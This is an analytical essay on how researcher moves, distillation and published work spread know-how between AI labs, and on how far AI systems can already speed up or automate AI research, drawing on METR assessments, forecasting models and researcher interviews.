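In December 2020 Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI, left the company. In 2021 he and several colleagues who had worked on GPT-3 founded Anthropic. OpenAI kept its lead at first. It released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and Anthropic only matched GPT-4 with Claude 3 in March 2024, more than three years after Amodei left. Anthropic has since moved ahead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models over time on a scale from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model.

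What Anthropic's founders knew about GPT-3 must have lost most of its value years ago, so it can't explain the company's present lead. Their judgement might explain it, but Anthropic has also raised billions of dollars from Amazon, Google and others, and most of its current staff joined after 2024. The founders' reputations probably helped to attract both the money and the staff, so top researchers can matter in ways that have little to do with picking experiments.

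Meta is a better test of the star-researcher view because it had money and chips before it hired top researchers. Its Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025, even though it owned one of the world's largest stocks of AI chips. That summer it hired dozens of researchers from its rivals, some for enormous sums, and in spring 2026 it released the first of its Muse Spark models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reports that by September 2 only two Claude models ranked above Meta's best.

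Chips alone hadn't put Meta in that position, but the recruits don't deserve all the credit either, because Meta also kept adding computing power and reorganised its AI work under new leadership. The score was also for a version that only Meta's partners could use. Several of the prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. Meta's rise continued anyway, so either the people who left weren't essential or they had already passed on what they knew.

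A lab's rank also depends on who released a model most recently. OpenAI had lost staff to Meta, and on September 2 no OpenAI model ranked above Meta's. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Astra a score of 53 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1, one of the two models that had beaten Meta's. Fable 5.1 had scored more than 62 in September and hadn't become worse, so the test must have become harder. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 in November (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), but because the test changed, this doesn't show that Meta has slipped from its 62 in September.

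Google lost two famous researchers within two days in June 2026. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) that Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer and co-leader of Google's Gemini models, announced on June 18 that he was joining OpenAI. On June 19 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the structure of proteins, announced that he was going to Anthropic. Four months later Google's new Gemini 4 Argon also scored 53, which put Google level with OpenAI.

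The tie is weak evidence about the long run, because most of the work on a model released in October probably took place before June. Jumper's departure might never show up in a ranking of general-purpose models, since he is known for his work in biology.

Shazeer had left Google once before, in 2021, after the company refused to release a chatbot he had helped build. OpenAI overtook Google while he was away. Google brought him back in 2024 through a deal worth about $2.7 billion, and its models then caught up. This sequence is not strong evidence for the star-researcher view, because Google had merged its two main AI groups in 2023 and released the first Gemini models before he returned.

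Co-founders have been leaving Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025. In July 2026 Lilian Weng became the fourth to leave within a year. She said the role was taking a toll on her health, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI days later. That month the company released its first model trained from scratch (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). The model has 975 billion parameters, but the company admitted that it wasn't the best available (Constantin, *Thinking Machines Inkling*, 2026).

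Supporters of the star-researcher view can blame the departures for this, while supporters of the compute view can point out that the company never had as many chips as OpenAI or Google. The company had also spent part of its first year on a tool for customising other developers' models. Investors don't seem to regard the departures as fatal. Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that by November a third of the team had left, some for Meta, yet the company was preparing to raise $5 billion at a valuation of up to $40 billion.

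In the first three cases, the lab that lost people stayed competitive, at least for the first few months. That fits the idea that recruits mainly bring knowledge, and it counts against the strongest form of the star-researcher view, in which a handful of departures would cripple a lab. But a moderate loss would be very hard to detect. If departures slowed a lab by 10% for a year, it would reach the same point about six weeks late, and rival labs now release models so often that nobody comparing rankings would notice the delay.

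### Recipes that move with staff

The clearest accounts of knowledge moving with people come from China. The 36Kr article that Wallstreetcn carried in September 2026 compares a training recipe to a dish that only a few cooks know how to make. Their restaurant does well until one of them changes jobs, after which no restaurant stays ahead for long but the food improves everywhere.

The article gives two examples. Zhou Chang led the training of models on images, video and text at Alibaba before joining ByteDance in the second half of 2024. The article credits him with a rapid breakthrough there that became the basis of Seedance, ByteDance's popular video generator. Cheng Ye'an was a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and moved to Moonshot in 2026. There he worked mainly on training Kimi K3 to act as a coding agent, an area in which Zhipu was particularly strong.

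In both cases the new employer improved in the newcomer's speciality, but either the newcomer's talent or the knowledge they brought could explain that. Job interviews are better evidence, because a company that rejects a candidate can gain their knowledge without their ability. According to Wallstreetcn, interviews have become the most frequent way for technical details to leak, because some candidates describe how their team works before they have an offer. American companies worry about this too. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of applicants.

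Other behaviour suggests that companies value the people themselves. An employee of one large company told 36Kr that the company had picked out a competitor's ten most important staff and tried to hire them all. If any refused, it encouraged them to start their own businesses and offered to help find investors. The company would gain neither talent nor recipes from the new businesses, so encouraging them to leave anyway makes sense only if it expected the loss to hurt the competitor. That expectation may have been wrong. ByteDance's Seed group lost nearly 70 key technical staff in 2025, and according to the article it still had so many good people that rivals were looking there for recruits.

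### How quickly other labs catch up

If know-how spreads easily, less advanced labs should never be far behind. Open-weight models offer a way to check this, because most of the best ones come from labs outside the leading three. Raschka measures an open model's lag from the first day a public closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The initial lag was only 52 days if Kimi's release is dated to October 23, when Moonshot began selling access to the model.

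Earlier lags were similar, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 in 2025. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. The true gap is probably wider. Closed labs may have had equally good models in-house for some time before releasing them, as Raschka notes, and open models do worse on unfamiliar tests. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

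Even a ten-month lag is short compared with a career. Whatever the top researchers at the closed labs know or can do, other people reproduce most of the results within a year. Some of this must be independent discovery, since many groups work on the same problems. The people catching up are also not necessarily ordinary researchers, because Moonshot has star researchers of its own.

Staff moves can't be the only way labs keep up with the leaders. On December 3, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leaders, nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi, even though Amazon can recruit from the American labs much more easily than Moonshot can. Two models are a small sample, but they suggest that a lab can keep up without being near the leaders' staff.

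Know-how can also spread without researchers changing employers, probably mainly through published papers and downloadable models. Although Thinking Machines has many former OpenAI staff, it based Inkling's architecture on DeepSeek-V3 and used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the later stages of training, according to 箫 (2026), in *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Here know-how went from China to the United States without anyone changing jobs.

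Training a model on another model's answers, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi's, is called distillation. American labs accuse Chinese ones of relying on it without permission. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) writes that Chinese labs released no flagship model for about two months after American labs strengthened their defences, and that critics took this as an admission of dependence on distillation. 佘 considers the subsequent release of Kimi K3.1 Pro a clear counterexample, but it is a fairly weak one because Moonshot could have collected its data before the defences were strengthened. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the previous model, K3, and attributes its improvement to the company's own optimizer and changes to the architecture. These could well account for much of the improvement, since answers from a rival's model don't reveal how to build a better optimizer.

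### When a star scientist dies

The loss of a researcher is easier to measure when they die than when they change jobs, because their ability and knowledge are lost to everyone instead of going to a competitor. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied what happened to the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003.

The economists began with 10,349 elite scientists, roughly the top 5% of the profession, chosen by criteria such as funding, citations, patents and prizes. Of these, 248 died at 67 or younger while still doing research. The economists removed 136 whose colleagues could have seen the death coming and prepared for it. On average, the remaining 112 had published 139 papers and died at 57. The economists then followed these stars' co-authors at American medical schools (5,267 pairs of star and co-author) and compared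 them with similar co-authors of stars who hadn't died.

After a star's death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and didn't recover. The fall was larger for co-authors who worked on closely related topics and for those whose star was more highly cited. It was no larger for co-authors of stars with good connections to the main funding agency, so the loss of those connections doesn't seem to be the reason. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas.

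Each star had 47 co-authors in the data. If each loses 5% to 8% of an average co-author's output, the total loss is

47 × 0.05 ≈ 2.4 to 47 × 0.08 ≈ 3.8

The death of a star scientist therefore reduces output by about as much as losing two to four ordinary collaborators, on top of the loss of the star's own work. This is good evidence that top scientists make other people more productive and that nobody fully replaces them. It also suggests that the effect on each colleague is modest. The effect could be larger in an AI lab, where a leader directs people's work every day, whereas most of the stars' co-authors ran their own laboratories. It could also be smaller, because a lab can put someone else in charge right away.

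### How many people would have to quit

On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI researchers write, notfnofn asked how many technical researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier progress over the next year (*notfnofn's shortform*). In this hypothetical, someone who knows every researcher's record picks the people whose loss would do the most damage, and the labs can hire replacements immediately.

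The commenter who replied in most detail answered an easier question, in which the people who quit are a random sample and the labs don't replace them. The commenter split progress into a part that comes from growing compute, which continues whoever leaves, and a part that depends on researchers. The commenter also assumed that people working in parallel get in each other's way, so a lab that loses nine-tenths of its researchers keeps about a fifth of their output (0.1 to the power of 0.7) rather than a tenth. The median estimate was that 94% of researchers would have to leave, and the middle of the range ran from 85% to 99%. In some runs of the model, even losing everyone wasn't enough, which the commenter acknowledged is absurd because people have to install the compute.

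Replies about chosen researchers gave much smaller numbers. One commenter attributed most of any lab's success to a few dozen people and guessed that about 100 at each lab would be very hard to replace. Another, who admitted to having no relevant knowledge, suggested between 25 and 1,000 in total. A third valued the best researchers at 10 to 50 times the worst in good standing, and said labs have plenty of good applicants to replace the worst. That ratio seems less extreme given the AI Futures Project's estimate that the best researcher in a thousand has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. If taste is lognormally distributed, the best has about 3.7² ≈ 14 times as much as the worst.

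The same assumptions allow a rough answer to the original question. The number of standard deviations above the median, z, at which the people above it hold exactly half of all taste is given by

Φ(0.44 − z) = 0.5, so z = 0.44

About 33% of researchers are above that point, so if the leading labs have 1,000 researchers between them, the best 330 would have to quit to halve the total. Another commenter, using similar assumptions, estimated 350 to 450. But if the labs replaced the 330 with median researchers, the total would fall by only about a fifth, and with such replacements no set of departures would halve it.

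People who think 100 resignations would be enough must therefore believe that a few researchers multiply the work of many others, or that they know things nobody has written down. The commenter who guessed 100 per lab gave examples of both: a researcher with a vision for a direction that nobody else has, and an engineer who wrote an entire subsystem that everyone depends on. A lab could recover from losing the engineer once someone else had learned how the subsystem works, but might never find out what the researcher would have tried next.

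## Whether AI must match top researchers to improve AI

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than any person could, since designing machines is one of those activities. That machine could then design a better one again. Good wrote, "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" and human intelligence would fall far behind (quoted in Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026).

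Frontier labs improve their models with thousands of staff, nearly all of whom are less skilled than the top researchers. If much of this work takes only a competent engineer, an AI system as good as a competent engineer can do part of it. AI could then speed up its own development long before it matched the best researchers. This is a weaker requirement than I. J. Good's, whose machine would have to outdo every researcher at every lab.

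### What follows from each argument

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because each new machine has to find improvements that the last one missed, and these may get harder to find. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some scale of ability, and each later gain is 80% as large as the one before. The total gain then approaches 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 points and never exceeds it. If each gain is instead 120% as large as the one before, the total grows without limit. Either could happen even if the first machine is cleverer than any person.

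The weaker requirement is easier to meet but leads to a weaker conclusion, which is that progress speeds up. By how much depends on the work that people still have to do. If their share of the original work is h, and AI does the rest s times as fast as they did, a project speeds up by a factor of

1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

If people must still do a fraction h of the work, the project can't speed up by more than 1/h times, however fast the AI becomes. If AI can take over only half the work, the project at most doubles its speed. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and AI could do everything else, the limit would be 20 times. Waiting for chips would lower both limits. Even so, a system with no research taste could speed up the project a lot.

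### An automated coder and an automated researcher

The forecasting model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* has separate milestones for an automated coder and a superhuman AI researcher. The automated coder can do all of a project's coding and so replace its entire coding staff. The superhuman AI researcher also has research taste equal to the best human's, and makes all human researchers obsolete.

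An AI system that only writes code speeds up experiments, while one that also chooses and interprets them replaces researchers. Suppose a team spends one day choosing an experiment, three days writing the code, two days running it and one day interpreting the result. A system that wrote the code almost instantly would shorten the cycle from seven days to four, letting the team run 1.75 times as many experiments. Better coding would not shorten the cycle further. A system that also chose and interpreted the experiments almost instantly would shorten the cycle to the two days of running time and leave the team with no work to do.

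Such a system would also choose better experiments. If it matched the best researcher in a thousand, the experiments it chose would be about 3.7 times as valuable as a median researcher's.

The time between the two milestones depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is at the first milestone, and how quickly that taste improves. After the second milestone, AI systems improve themselves without human help. Progress can then keep accelerating through better taste alone, but only if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Good's argument depends on much the same condition. In some of the model's simulations, superintelligence follows within months, while in others the acceleration dies down until the lab gets more compute.

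*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the second milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A company would presumably stop hiring median researchers well before that, once a system with median taste cost less than they do. So even to replace researchers, AI doesn't have to match the best ones, unless the aim is to replace them all.

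### How much of the work AI does now

AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other task. At Google, it generated half of new code by early 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, and at Anthropic it wrote 90% of the lines by February. Chan and colleagues also quote Amodei as saying that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. At a workshop that Toner and colleagues helped organise in July 2025, an employee of a frontier lab described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

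The amount of code is a poor guide to the speed of research. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck, it limits how much faster coding can increase even the amount of code. For example, if engineers used to spend half their time on other work, and every project still needs as much of it, instant coding could at most double the number of projects and therefore the amount of code. If a lab's output of code rises much more than that, either the other work was not such a strict bottleneck, or engineers are now writing code that wasn't worth writing before. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

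METR measures ability more directly. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

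The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those estimates as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

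Horizons are much shorter for real work inside the labs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the horizons that METR's chart implies for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier than a benchmark. METR's results and the labs' figures can both be right, because a benchmark task has a clear goal and an automatic check, while a real task may depend on undocumented code and on what a colleague decides next week. An agent that is reliable for only an hour of real work can still save an engineer a lot of time, but the engineer has to divide the project into hour-long pieces.

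METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The gain over working without AI could be much larger. However, the study covered a single task with an easily measured goal, the kind of work that suits AI best.

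### Whether AI is speeding up progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether AI's help makes models improve faster. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason. It tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

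Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which fits a calculation in which the causes multiply:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

They call this a much bigger deal than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on compute. By the earlier formula for labour and compute, with equal weights and the same chips, a lab would need about three times the labour to go 1.7 times as fast if ρ is close to 0, and nearly six times if ρ = −1.

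The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. Anthropic had the right to redact the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends on unreleased models, which outsiders can't test.

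The acceleration may also be limited to certain kinds of task. In an earlier analysis of public benchmarks, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy for labs to use reinforcement learning. Both skills matter for building AI, but a lab whose models improve twice as fast at coding isn't necessarily progressing twice as fast on everything else.

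But Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so they are unlikely to have seen one just because they were looking for it. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July. Even if the true acceleration is only 1.4 times, AI is already making a real difference to AI development, provided AI caused most of that acceleration.

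### Whether AI has research taste

The models that made this difference still seem to be worse than experienced researchers at judging research. On the TASTE benchmark of August 2026, where guessing would score 50%, researchers scored 77% and the best model, Fable 5, scored 60%. Two other models that do very well on general tests, Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored close to 50%. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so each model's score has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, and even 60% is barely distinguishable from chance.

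The researchers often disagreed with each other too. Baig and colleagues had Opus 4.6 write the proposals, and researchers scored each one from 1 to 5. Before discussion, the estimated agreement was only 53%. Discussing the proposals and keeping only strongly felt judgements raised it to 68%, and keeping only pairs of proposals scored at least two points apart raised it further. Some of the early disagreement came from misreading, but some was about whether a technique would work. If experienced researchers agree only on the clearest cases, a model can match a typical researcher with less skill at judging proposals than the word "taste" suggests.

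Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If these are 74 of the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each proposal answers it. This consistent mistake may be easier to correct than a general lack of judgement. Anthropic has released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 since the test, so the best score could well be higher now.

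METR found similar weaknesses in November, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs a result to reward, and a lab may not know for months whether a research direction was a good choice. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it can't, based on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval benchmark.

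Lifland and colleagues' model implies a higher level of taste. When they keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate of the speed-up, AI's research taste in September 2026 typically equals that of a median researcher. This is an inference from the speed-up, not a measurement. It could be consistent with TASTE if AI is better at everyday choices, such as which learning rates to try, than at comparing whole safety projects. Alternatively, the model may overestimate taste because fast coding accounts for more of the speed-up than it assumes.

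METR's assessment was also the main reason all the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Forecasts that depend heavily on one company's data could easily move back to later dates.

### Easy gains and hard ones

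If AI can do a competent engineer's work but lacks the best researchers' judgement, it may soon run out of improvements it can find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, but slowly. AI agents pick faster for the same money, but reach only the lowest share of the apples, λ. If a lab spends p on people, who find apples at rate r, and a on agents, who find them at rate s, the share of apples left is

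λe^(−rp − sa) + (1 − λ)e^(−rp)

The first term covers the low apples, which both people and agents can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach. The table gives the share left in a made-up case where agents can reach 60% of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people (λ = 0.6, r = 0.1, s = 1).

| Total spending | Agents only | People only | Agents first, then people |
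|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 90% | 62% |
| 3 | 43% | 74% | 43% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 21% |
| 20 | 40% | 14% | 8% |

Agents do far better than people at first, but then get stuck at 40% and fall behind. The best plan is to spend on agents until another dollar on people brings just as much, which here happens at

ln(0.6 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.1)) ≈ 2.6

and to spend the rest on people. A better model can reach higher. If λ rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the agents get stuck at 20% instead of 40%. Progress by agents alone would therefore come in jumps, one for each new model, though labs release models so often that the jumps may blur together.

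In this model, more copies of an agent are a poor substitute for more people. Cunningham and Shetty estimated that as of March 2026 an agent could improve a well-optimised program by as much as a professional would in about a week, though elsewhere the same note gives about a month. Running the agent twice wouldn't match two weeks of professional work, because the first run would already have found most of the easy improvements.

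Their examples fit this pattern. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a program that trains a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. Karpathy hadn't found them himself, but they were mostly adjustments to settings. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two of the improvements from AI systems saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, compared with 21% for Muon. The AI system that set the June record cut the time by about 5%. That fits the model if newer systems can reach higher branches, but it is only one record.

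Shallow improvements can still be worth a lot to a large company. Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, sped up an important part of Gemini's training software by 23%. It also found a better way to schedule jobs, which freed 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

How soon agents get stuck depends on the kind of research. Cunningham and Shetty guess that most improvements to pre-training are hard to reach, because testing an idea at scale is slow and expensive. Agents can more easily improve prompts and the software around a model, since they can try many versions cheaply. If so, AI will take longest to contribute to the work where experience with large training runs matters most.

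The model covers only agents that work alone, so it leaves out any help they give to people. It also treats the set of possible improvements as fixed, although a human discovery like the transformer creates many new easy ones. Most importantly, AI research differs from other kinds of optimisation because the improvements agents find make the next agent more capable. Cunningham and Shetty find that this could lead to explosive growth only if each doubling of the agents' time horizon produces enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. Nobody knows whether this condition holds today. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, so any stall may be short.

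### What researchers expect

People at frontier labs are more confident than academics that AI will take over AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had worked at one before, and nine were academics. Most of those at the labs saw a fairly clear path through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

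One lab scientist thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". A doctoral student disagreed, arguing that groundbreaking ideas take deeper intelligence and that nobody can recognise one in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, so opinion did not divide entirely between labs and universities.

Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought that AI could easily produce plenty of ideas, and that the last obstacle would be research taste, the ability to tell good ideas from bad.

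Lab researchers may be more confident because they have watched several generations of models overcome supposed limits, sometimes before the public could. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a lab, and labs have investors to impress. Several interviewees said that scepticism is part of university culture, and that talking about an intelligence explosion can harm an academic's reputation. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and only 25 agreed, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously. Twenty of the 25 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

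So far, events have supported the labs' view on coding, while METR's and Anthropic's tests of judgement fit the academics' doubts about ideas. More data may not settle the disagreement. Toner and colleagues found a similar split at their workshop between people who expected rapid automation and those who expected an early plateau, and warned that each side would interpret new evidence through its own assumptions about how research works. For example, someone who expects a plateau can accept that Anthropic is moving twice as fast and conclude that it is using up the easy improvements twice as fast.

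### Skills that gain value when coding is cheap

If agents can turn any idea into a working experiment within an hour, the skills that AI can replace, such as coding, become less valuable. Designing experiments, interpreting unexpected results and deciding which projects get compute become more important, because a lab needs these skills to use all the code that agents write.

To see why, suppose a lab's engineers can code ten experiments a month and its chips can run ten. The lab can run them all, so nobody has to choose. Then agents start coding 200 a month, but the chips can still run only ten. Someone who picks ten at random gains nothing from having more to choose from. A researcher whose forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the experiments' true values picks ones that are on average about one standard deviation better than random picks. The same research taste is therefore much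 more valuable to the lab than it was before.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people may spend more of their time verifying that AI systems designed and ran experiments correctly. This is difficult because some bugs cause no visible error and agents produce far more code than anyone can read. Engineers who can design automatic checks, or divide a vague problem into pieces that an agent can finish reliably, should therefore stay in demand.

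However, these skills may become harder to acquire. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who do less hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to spot errors. Today's senior staff gained much of that knowledge by writing and debugging code. A lab that gives all this work to agents will still have experts for some years, but may not train new ones.

Models now match skilled people on many coding and optimisation tasks, so pure programming ability is probably becoming less scarce. Engineers' experience of managing very large training runs should stay valuable for longer, because each run costs so much that neither people nor agents get much practice.

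Research taste may not stay scarce either. If models become as good at judging experiments as they are at coding them, a lab can run as many copies of a good judge as it has chips for. Until then, faster coding makes the best human judges more valuable, so their pay could keep rising until shortly before AI systems can replace them.
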